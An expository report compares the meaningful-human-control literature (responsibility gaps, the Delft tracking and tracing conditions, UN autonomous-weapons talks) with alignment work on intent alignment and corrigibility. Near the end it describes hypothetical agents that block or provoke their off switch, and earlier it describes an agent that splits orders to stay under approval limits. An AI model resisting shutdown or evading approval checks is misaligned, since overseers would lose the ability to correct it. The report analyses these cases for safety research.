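# Meaningful human control and AI alignment: how two literatures on controlling AI developed apart

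## What each literature means by control

Meaningful human control and AI alignment are two fields of research on how people can stay in charge of machines that act by themselves. Meaningful human control started as a demand in the international debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after activation. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands then developed it into a general theory. AI alignment came from computer scientists and philosophers who worried that a capable AI might pursue something other than what its makers intended. Researchers in both fields write about "control" but mostly mean different things by it.

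Suppose a manager at a chair manufacturer hands her purchasing to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The agent reads stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays invoices, dozens of times a day. It then switches to a cheaper foam for the seats. The supplier's data sheet states plainly that the foam does not meet the fire standard for furniture, but nobody at the firm reads it until two thousand chairs have gone out to schools.

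Who is responsible for the chairs? The manager never saw the order, the company that sold her the agent had never heard of the foam, and the supplier had been open about its product. Was the agent trying to buy what the manager would have wanted, or did it have another goal, such as the lowest possible invoice? If she now tells it to stop ordering, will it stop?

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The head of a research group lets an agent handle her professional correspondence, and it sorts messages, drafts replies and turns down minor requests, dozens an hour. Like the purchasing manager, she loses the benefit of delegating if she checks every action, but if she only looks over the general pattern from time to time, her check is too coarse to hold the agent to her commitments, such as confidentiality.

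Whether anyone is to blame for a harm is a separate question from what the agent was trying to do. An agent might try to buy exactly what the manager wants, misread the data sheet, and cause a harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Or the manager might have used the agent despite several warnings that it hides costs from its users, in which case she is responsible for the result even though the agent was never trying to serve her. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes this split as two channels of influence. Alignment shapes what the model does, through training and limits at run time. Accountability influences the person who exercises delegated authority, by changing which outcomes matter to her. A manager who could lose her job over the foam has a reason to read data sheets that the agent lacks.

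### Who answers for a bad purchase

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the rule people already use to assign blame when a machine does harm. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and otherwise the maker is. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. Matthias thought this rule rested on a condition about control, that a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on them. An operating manual transfers control from maker to user because it lets the user predict what the machine will do.

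Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation and that no one at the company could have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias thought such cases were multiplying and called them responsibility gaps, meaning harms that an autonomous system causes and for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

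He considered having a human expert check everything the machine does, but rejected the idea. People build many of these machines for places where no expert is available, or for jobs that are too fast for one, such as directing sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. He also thought it unrealistic to give the machines up. He did allow that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an elevator without proper warning of its dangers. Similarly, in the case of the chairs, even if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the choice of foam, someone may still be responsible for selling the agent, or for letting it place orders unchecked.

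Matthias's elevator went on learning after installation, but a purchasing agent like this one usually runs on a language model that has finished training, so that part of his argument applies less here. The rest applies well enough, because no programmer wrote the rule by which the agent preferred one foam to another, and what it does depends on quotes and emails from strangers.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised a similar problem using a military example. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered, with no malfunction and no confusion in its orders, and asked whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming them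 to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible for those that do. Sparrow agreed with this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing her for a decision she did not control. The remaining candidate is the machine, but Sparrow held that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and he saw no prospect of a machine that could suffer in the relevant way.

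Sparrow made this argument without using Matthias's phrase "responsibility gap", but later writers cite both men for the idea. Matthias expected society to go on using learning machines and urged it to find a way to deal with the gap, while Sparrow concluded that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical. He argued that a just war requires that someone can answer for the people killed in it, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. That objection does not apply to buying foam, but the difficulty of assigning blame does, with the software company in place of the programmers and the manager in place of the officer.

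Today's agents add more candidates. The chain from the language model's developer to the manager may include a company that turned the model into a purchasing product and a technician who connected it to the firm's bank account. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the division of responsibility along such a chain as an open research problem, including how to determine who controlled which decision and when the duty to step in passes from one party to the next. The manager's case is still fairly easy because a known person is in charge of the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no identifiable owner, which might run for a long time before anything went wrong.

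Meaningful human control is a proposal for preventing responsibility gaps. The term means the kind of human control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) similarly describes it as the right kind of control to avoid such gaps.

The word "meaningful" is there to rule out token control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the founding text of the Delft theory, point out that a person can be present, and even able to intervene, without having the kind of control that responsibility requires. Their example is an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. A manager who clicks "approve" on sixty orders before lunch has little more control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what someone in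 her position needs before it makes sense to hold her responsible, namely the authority to halt the action, a view of what is going on, tools to change it, and time to use them. Without these, blame goes to whoever was closest.

A firm also cannot put a manager in control by writing her name on a form. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, note that the law does not let anyone declare a person to be in control merely to have somebody to hold accountable. Some independent test must first establish whether she is in control. The Delft theory's test has two conditions. The system's behaviour must change when the relevant human reasons change (tracking), and at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand it, and its moral stakes, well enough to answer for it (tracing).

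### Whether the agent does what the manager wants

Alignment researchers often call the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts its principal. In the example that is the manager, or perhaps the firm, and the two may want different things. The word comes from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation to someone who knows more about the work than the person who ordered it. Baum and colleagues explain that part of the theory still applies to AI, since a principal can list the actions she authorises, require reports and set limits. But its central assumption, that the agent has interests of its own which the right incentives will bring into line with the principal's, does not. A human buyer might respond to a bonus, whereas the worry with an AI is that it has inherited or developed dispositions that depart from what the principal asked for.

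An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this definition in almost these words on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition doesn't require the AI to succeed, so an intent-aligned agent can still buy the wrong foam because it misread a table or did not know which standard applied to schools. A good purchasing record is also weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, because a misaligned agent can buy the right foam for months if the cheapest product happens to be suitable.

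*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why developers may need to change an AI's goal after release. First, they may have specified the goal badly, as when a chatbot that learned to seek users' approval flatters them. A purchasing agent would have the same problem if its training rewarded savings on last year's prices. Second, the goal may be sound but the agent may have generalised wrongly from its training examples, so that it behaves sensibly in a normal market and badly in a shortage. Third, the people in charge may change their minds. The chair firm might decide to buy only from local suppliers, and an agent that had been serving it well would then need a different goal.

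Changing an agent's goal is easy only if the agent lets it happen. Corrigibility is the property of an AI that accepts, and does not work against, being corrected, changed or switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea to alignment research and gave a reason to expect AI systems to lack it. An agent that is maximising something will usually get less of it if someone turns the agent off or gives it a different goal. An agent that maximises savings, for example, will save less if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist even if it feels no fear of death or resentment. Much of the paper is about the shutdown problem, which is trying to write a goal that gives an agent no reason either to resist its off switch or to get someone to press it.

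A corrigible purchasing agent stops when the manager tells it to, and does not hide the data sheet that might prompt her to stop it. A non-corrigible agent might split one large order into several small ones to stay under the amount that needs her approval. Soares and colleagues acknowledged that simple programs are easy to shut down, but argued that problems begin once a system is capable enough to consider ways to avoid being shut down.

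Intent alignment does not guarantee corrigibility, at least in the everyday sense of the words. An agent could be trying to do what the manager wants and still carry on after she tells it to stop, because it has concluded that she will later thank it for the price it got. An agent pursuing the wrong goal might also stop as soon as she tells it to.

### Control as a relation and control as a safeguard

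In the literature on meaningful human control, "control" means a relation between people and a system that makes it fair to hold those people responsible. Good results are not enough to establish it. If the agent had happened to choose a fireproof foam, the manager would have been no more in control of the choice. In alignment research, the word mostly means a safeguard against an AI's own aims, where an "aim" is whatever its behaviour steers towards and need not involve any inner experience. Limits on what the agent may spend, monitoring of its messages and a working off switch are controls in this sense. Soares and colleagues regarded restraint as second best to building a system with no incentive to resist its makers, and they thought it unwise to build one that had the incentive and merely lacked the means.

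Each kind of control can exist without the other. With a perfect off switch and no information about what the agent is buying, the manager has a safeguard but is in a poor position to answer for the foam. Sparrow's artillery officer is the opposite case, since he cannot call back a shell in flight but is responsible for where it lands.

Work on meaningful human control is concerned with safety as well as blame. Abbink and colleagues distinguish backward-looking responsibility, answering for harm already done, from forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent it, and they expect meaningful human control to serve both. Keeping a person in a position to catch a machine's mistakes sounds much like what an alignment researcher wants from an off switch. But the duty to prevent harm falls on a person, who has to be ready and able to act, while corrigibility is a property of the AI.

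### Where each literature begins and ends

In this report, the meaningful human control literature means writing that treats the responsibility gap as the problem and some form of human control as the answer. Matthias and Sparrow raised the problem. The term became prominent through papers that Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, circulated from 2013. The founding theoretical text is the 2018 article by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Giulio Mecacci, Herman Veluwenkamp and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert are among those who have developed the theory since. Their work appears mainly in journals of philosophy, ethics and technology, such as *Philosophy & Technology* and *AI and Ethics*, while the earlier policy writing appeared mainly in papers for United Nations meetings on weapons.

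Research on meaningful human control extends well beyond the philosophical work from Delft. The 2024 research handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce has parts on philosophy, law and engineering. It covers transport, decision support, medical care and the military, and does not try to settle on one notion of meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) extends the idea to AI systems in general. The Delft work bears most directly on alignment, so the law of armed conflict and the design of controls for particular vehicles get little attention here.

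Alignment research here means work on what an AI is trying to do and whether it accepts correction. Its early texts include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Christiano's definition of intent alignment, and the 2015 paper on corrigibility, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of this work has appeared as workshop papers, preprints and posts on online forums such as LessWrong, and less of it in journals. This field, too, is wider than the part that matters for the comparison. Many researchers also count as alignment the question of which values an AI ought to serve, and some use the word for nearly everything that would make advanced AI turn out well.

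Research on human oversight is related to both literatures. It comes largely from the study of how people supervise automated machinery, and has gained importance because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and colleagues draw heavily on this research, but their paper belongs to the meaningful human control literature because they build their account on the tracking condition.

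## Meaningful human control, from the weapons debate to the Delft theory

From 2013, Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Abbink and colleagues find two ideas behind this demand. The first is that letting a machine use force without human control is morally and legally troubling, and the second is that token control does not make it less troubling. In a 2016 briefing paper for the United Nations talks, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave an example of token control in which someone presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts him, with no clear idea of what he is doing.

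Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had published a primer on the phrase a year earlier. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, counts them among the critics who objected to using the phrase without agreement on what it meant or how to apply it.

Campaigners had several objections to autonomous weapons, and human control seemed to answer all of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe three. The law of war requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh harm to bystanders against military gain, which a robot may be unable to do. Letting a machine decide who lives and who dies may be wrong however well it decides, which was the Holy See's position. And after a war crime there may be a responsibility gap.

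Governments accepted the phrase more readily than a ban. By November 2015 only nine states had called for banning fully autonomous weapons in advance, but the International Committee of the Red Cross saw broad agreement among states that people should keep control of a weapon's critical functions. Abbink and colleagues offer some reasons for this. A state can accept a demand for control and still build some autonomous functions into its weapons. Diplomats without technical training have a fair idea of what control is. And nobody first has to settle what counts as "autonomous", a question that had long seemed intractable.

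The US Department of Defense set out its own formula in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, some months before Article 36's first paper on the subject. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department kept those words when it revised the directive in 2023. The wording did not start as a reply to Article 36, but American diplomats have defended it since. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that it valued the flexibility of "appropriate" because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot approve each shot, but the captain can decide beforehand when to switch the defensive guns to automatic.

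A commander who thinks carefully before a launch has exercised judgment, even if nobody can control whom the weapon kills afterwards. Kerstin Vignard, who wrote on the question for the UN's disarmament research institute in 2014, thought "judgment" the more passive word and "control" the more precise one. She also took the demand for meaningful human control to imply that people are responsible for the decisions in each attack. The American side has a point too, because many ordinary guided missiles are not steered by anyone after launch, and few people regard those as out of control.

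### The UN talks in 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a single draft from session to session. In September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

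The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Their report affirms that complying with international law takes human control and judgment, which combines the campaigners' term, "control", with the American one, "judgment". But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had the draft's references to weapons design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. They also had its scope narrowed from all international law to the law of armed conflict. The loss of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability matters most for control. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who operates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or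 when and where, and a commander who can neither predict nor explain a strike is in a poor position to answer for it. Washington had also wanted flexibility in the passages on exercising human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

Campaigners hoped that the convention's review conference in November would turn the report into a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

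The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with less than that. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument, and they may recommend whether it should be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a significant achievement and says a binding treaty is still possible, while the Red Cross regrets a missed opportunity. Some observers and former military officials would now consider moving the talks to a forum where one state cannot block the rest.

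A clearer theory of control would probably not have changed this outcome, since the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding rules, however they are worded. But anyone who wants to write or apply a binding rule will need such a theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained in 2018 that policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of meaningful human control from which to derive regulations or design guidelines. They tried to supply one in their article.

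### Guidance control, from a person to a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a much older debate about whether people are responsible for their actions if everything they do has causes. Libertarians about free will hold that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape those causes. A machine has no such power, so on that view handing it a decision may seem to end responsibility for that decision. Free will sceptics think nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have causes, provided they control them in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory, without taking sides in the wider debate, because it allows people to remain responsible for some of the decisions they delegate.

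The theory comes from the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set it out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which depends on the mechanism that led to the action, meaning the process by which she came to decide. The mechanism must be her own, and it must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations it would enable her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it.

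An agoraphobic man who sees someone in the street in need of help may know that he ought to go out, but he lacks guidance control if his phobia would keep him indoors almost however good the reasons for going. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but the mechanism he acts on belongs to the brainwasher. By contrast, someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted the coin as her method, so she cannot blame it for the result.

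Fischer and Ravizza look at the dispositions of the mechanism that was at work, in the sense that a glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it. They do not require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. This makes the theory easier to apply to machines, because engineers can investigate a machine's dispositions without deciding whether it has free will.

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. To apply their account to weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to philosophers who think that a mind can extend into the tools it uses. They suggest that a commander who attacks with an autonomous weapon acts through a mechanism that includes the weapon, its software and sensors, the interface and the people who operate it. One can then ask whether this whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether it is somebody's own,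 as Fischer and Ravizza ask of a mind. The machine does not become a responsible agent on this view, because it is only part of the means by which people act.

This step is easier to accept for responsiveness than for ownership, because a weapon that strangers built and a ministry bought is hardly anyone's own in the way that a habit of thought is. The Delft theory deals with this by making ownership depend on whether someone understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

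### Tracking and tracing

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who used it to explain what knowledge is. Suppose that a commander relies on a sensor system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the presence of children if both of these statements are true:

- If there were no children, the system would not report any.
- If there were children, the system would report them.

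Both statements cover situations that may never occur, so a good record does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that had learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The theory does not demand perfection. Much machine learning is probabilistic, and people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

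A system under meaningful human control has to track both the facts and the moral reasons that the relevant people have in light of them. If the people at the target were not children but young men carrying explosives, the commander might have reason to attack, and the system's behaviour should change with her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not count a system that fails at this as under meaningful human control, even if it is efficient and its results are worthy. They compare such a system to a person on strong drugs, whose mind still causes his actions but no longer governs them rationally.

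Their definition requires the reasons to be human but does not settle whose reasons count. The candidates include designers, operators, legislators and policymakers. A self-driving car should obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, even if its driver interprets them in an unusual way. Choosing among the candidates is a moral decision, so two people can accept the tracking condition but disagree about whether a particular car satisfies it.

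Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept an uncomfortable consequence of this openness. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and still use it in an unlawful attack for the military advantage. The weapon does what she wants, she understands it, and she is clearly to blame, so it is under meaningful human control on the Delft theory. The theory is meant to ensure that somebody is accountable for such an attack, and other rules have to forbid it.

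Tracing also has a source in the philosophy of responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. When machines are involved, responsibility often traces back to other people. Pilots, for example, normally defer to an airliner's collision avoidance system when they have only a split second to react. A pilot ought to check in advance that his cockpit will allow him to do his duty in an emergency, but he cannot inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did the work badly, responsibility for a crash may trace back to that person. Designers should let users make these advance checks without undue difficulty.

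The tracing condition requires that the same person be in a position to understand two things. The first is what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and the second is that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

A system can satisfy tracking and fail tracing. Suppose that an army uses an autonomous weapon only in open desert, where it reliably recognises enemy vehicles and would hold its fire if a civilian car came near. This is what its commanders want, so in the desert the weapon tracks their reasons. Its programmers know that it would make mistakes in a town, but they regard decisions about its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept this, but they have had little training and believe that the weapon works anywhere. No one person both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. If the army moves the weapon to a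 town and it destroys a school bus, the programmers will blame the commanders, who will reply that nobody warned them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this division between programmers and commanders, though not the desert setting, and conclude that tracing fails and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

Better procedures alone may not close such a gap. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because the rules require it. They also worry that people who depend on computers for their decisions come to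 feel less responsible for the consequences. They see tracing as partly preventive, because someone who understands the weapon and knows that she will have to answer for it has a reason to stop it in time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stand between two camps on when control has to take place. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda, in a 2016 chapter on NATO's targeting process, argued that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, if the commanders who deployed it followed proper targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier and from further away, which puts them nearer to the American directive than to critics who want a decision for every strike. But they reject Roorda's assumption that existing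 practices will be enough, and they agree with the critics that current robots in unstructured surroundings fail the tracking condition.

They allow that a highly autonomous weapon could one day be under meaningful human control. Anyone who shares the Holy See's view will find this the weak point of the theory. The theory explains how people could remain responsible for what a weapon does, and how the weapon could respond to the reasons behind the law of war, but it gives no reason to think that a machine must never make the decision to kill.

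### Near and distant reasons in a car that drives itself

Human reasons range from wanting to change lanes to wanting fewer deaths on the road, and the tracking condition does not specify which ones a system should respond to. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio took up this problem in a 2020 article on dual-mode cars, which can be driven by a person or drive themselves, as with Tesla's Autopilot.

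They arranged reasons by their distance from what the car does. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as the driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are further away, such as her plan to get home safely and, further still, society's norm that cars should not endanger pedestrians. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, explains that distal reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, while proximal reasons concern how it applies it. Distal reasons are also more abstract and extend over a longer time.

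Traffic psychologists already had a similar division between strategic control (choosing a route), tactical control (overtaking), and operational control (steering and braking). By that standard, a driver who switches to automated mode gives up most of her control. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, the car no longer responds to her proximal reasons, but it may still respond to her plan to get home and to the reasons for which a legislature set the speed limit. A car that stops a tired driver from pulling out in front of a cyclist may therefore be under more meaningful human control than one that obeys him, even though the driver has less control over it.

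One person's reasons at different distances can conflict, as when a driver who is late wants to rush an amber light but also wants to arrive safely. Reasons can also favour an action she had not thought of. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, discuss an automated car that recognises an accident ahead, slows down and leaves the road. They think the car should remind its driver of her duty to help the victims. This duty is a distal reason that applies to her even if she had no intention of helping. The scale orders such reasons by distance but does not determine which should take priority.

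Later work at Delft made the scale more like an engineering tool. Calvert and co-workers added the automated car and its surroundings, and proposed a score for how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. They also described how control can improve over time, as drivers gain experience with their cars and as regulators and manufacturers, who can change the system, see how it performs. A score makes it easier to compare two designs, but someone still has to decide what should count towards it.

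Distal reasons also matter for blame, since looking only at the person closest to an accident can leave out others who may share responsibility. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, when its automated system did not brake in time and the operator on board did not step in. Abbink and colleagues note that only the operator was held liable in court, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed to the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. Abbink and colleagues think the state's regulator arguably bears some responsibility too.

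### Medicine, hiring and four design properties

Road traffic is one of the fields where researchers have done the most to apply the Delft theory, while Calvert thinks progress has stalled in defence. Researchers have also applied the idea to truck convoys, smart homes and social media moderation.

The theory has been applied less in medicine so far. Surgical robots mostly copy a surgeon's hand movements in real time, which leaves little doubt about who is in control. Programs that propose a diagnosis or treatment raise harder questions, because they often do at least as well as physicians in some complex analyses, such as those of skin conditions. A doctor's ability to answer for a decision based on such advice depends largely on how well she understands the program, which is a question about tracing. Calvert finds that nobody has yet developed a framework for applying meaningful human control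 explicitly in healthcare, and he attributes this to there always being a clear human controller in charge. That explanation may be too reassuring, because a doctor who is formally in charge but accepts every diagnosis on the screen has about as much control as Roff and Moyes's man at the fire button.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted to give designers something more concrete than tracking and tracing. The team, which came from engineering, computer science, design, ethnography and philosophy, brainstormed solutions and grouped the results into four properties. They illustrate these with an automated car and a hypothetical hiring program. The program scores applicants' recorded answers to an employer's questions by relating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on interviews with the firm's current staff and on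 the staff's performance reviews. Neither the applicants nor the employer learns how it arrived at a score.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated system can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which it ought to operate, because a hammer can be used as a weapon but should not be. For the hiring program, the domain would include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. Designers then have to keep the system inside the domain, for instance with the kind of software that stops a pilot from exceeding an aircraft's limits. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce than physical ones, because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. So Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues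 want people, not the AI, to decide when the system may depart from its domain.

People and AI also need compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. If the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. In hiring, the problem may be that a word such as "competence" means different things to the employer, to the applicants and in the program's training data.

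Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Giving the driver final authority breaks this rule if hours of inactivity have left her unaware of the traffic. So does giving final authority to a manager who signs off on the program's recommendations without assessing the applicants herself.

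Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. People who make morally significant decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and anyone who later investigates a bad outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it. This would require designers and users to record their decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may be stricter than the tracing condition of 2018, which requires only that one suitable person understand the system, even if an investigator could never find that person.

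They think that a system which completely lacks one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and improving any of them should improve control. They did not build or test a system, so these are reasoned proposals.

They also call control necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. It makes people responsible and able to act on their responsibility, but it does not protect human rights or the environment, or stop anyone from knowingly running a system unethically. An employer who wants to exclude older applicants, and knows exactly how his program does it, may have the program well under control as far as he is concerned.

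### The case for locating control in the whole system

Critics of autonomous machines often want a competent person at the controls. The Delft theorists think this requires too much of that person and too little of everyone else. Some systems act faster than anyone can check, and a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour is poorly prepared to take over in a second. Giving her the final say does little for safety and mainly provides someone to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as ethical or legal scapegoats in this way.

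Merel Ekelhof, who studied military decision-making, argued that an army distributes control over a weapon among many people, most of whom have no direct link to the weapon. By the time a pilot or gunner acts, planners have often chosen the target and the weapon. The pilot also depends on mechanics he has never met. If we looked only at the last person in the chain, we would miss most of the decisions that determine what happens, and so most of the opportunities to prevent harm.

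Looking at the whole system also gives designers more options. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, engineers can try to improve the car, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a city can also build separate lanes. A licensing authority can require drivers to train for the moments when they have to take over. In the military case, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish several policies. A force can confine a weapon to a limited set of missions and places, make every critical action depend on a human, or have people watch the weapon and intervene when needed. They propose rules that would match the kind of human control to the mission, the location and the way the weapon works.

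Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car cannot be drunk. People who locate control in the whole system, and so do not insist on a human at every step, can welcome such a car and still demand that its makers and regulators answer for it. They can also connect the control of a single machine to the political aim that a society should steer the development of its technology and not simply adapt to whatever engineers produce.

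Mary Cummings, an American researcher on human-machine interaction, drew a different conclusion from the mistakes people make with automation. She argued in 2019 that it would be better to certify that a weapon performs well enough than to insist on human control over it. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, which the certifier exercises from a distance, and that the two approaches agree. This reading makes meaningful human control a broad concept, but it still excludes some certified weapons, because the tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or deploying the weapon both understands what it can do and accepts that she will have to answer for it.

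A related worry is that when control is spread over a hundred people, none of them has enough to be responsible. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that many interacting technologies make it worse. The Delft theorists reply that tracing requires at least one person with both the knowledge and the sense of duty, so a company cannot satisfy it by combining its engineers' knowledge with its managers' sense of duty. But one person is a low minimum for a product with millions of users. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give no general answer to how much control is enough. They expect it to vary by field, and they think researchers will have to find it by building systems with the people those systems affect.

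## Alignment research on intent and corrigibility

The Delft theorists expect a lot from people and treat the machine as part of the means by which people act. Alignment researchers began instead with the worry that a capable machine might have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Soares and colleagues studied the most basic correction, switching the machine off, because they thought it raised the same difficulties as other corrections in a simpler form.

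According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the agent should repair it or at least report it. If the agent builds other agents or rewrites itself, the programmers must still be able to correct the result. They thought that failure to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project.

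Soares and colleagues rejected two simple remedies for an AI that resists correction. The first is to leave the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it has something to learn from people. They imagined an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, and whose programmers assume they can always correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The AI would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. The second remedy is to add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the off switch. The AI then has a reason to look for ways of misleading the programmers that fall outside their definition of deception. Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if its makers expect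 the search to fail.

### Why an agent blocks its off switch

Suppose an agent earns 10 for finishing a task and 0 if its programmers switch it off first. It expects them to use the switch half the time. It can block the switch, but doing so lowers its reward by 1. Leaving the switch alone would earn it 5 on average, while blocking it guarantees 9, so the agent blocks the switch.

With these numbers, the agent does better by blocking shutdown whenever the chance of shutdown exceeds 10%. This threshold is not very reassuring, because programmers are most likely to try to shut the agent down when it is doing something they dislike.

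An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when told to, but the reward has to be the right size. The table gives the agent's average total reward for three sizes of shutdown reward, assuming that the agent can also provoke its programmers into switching it off, and that this too always works and reduces its total reward by 1.

| Payment for shutting down | Leaves the switch alone | Blocks the switch | Provokes a shutdown |
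|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | 14 |

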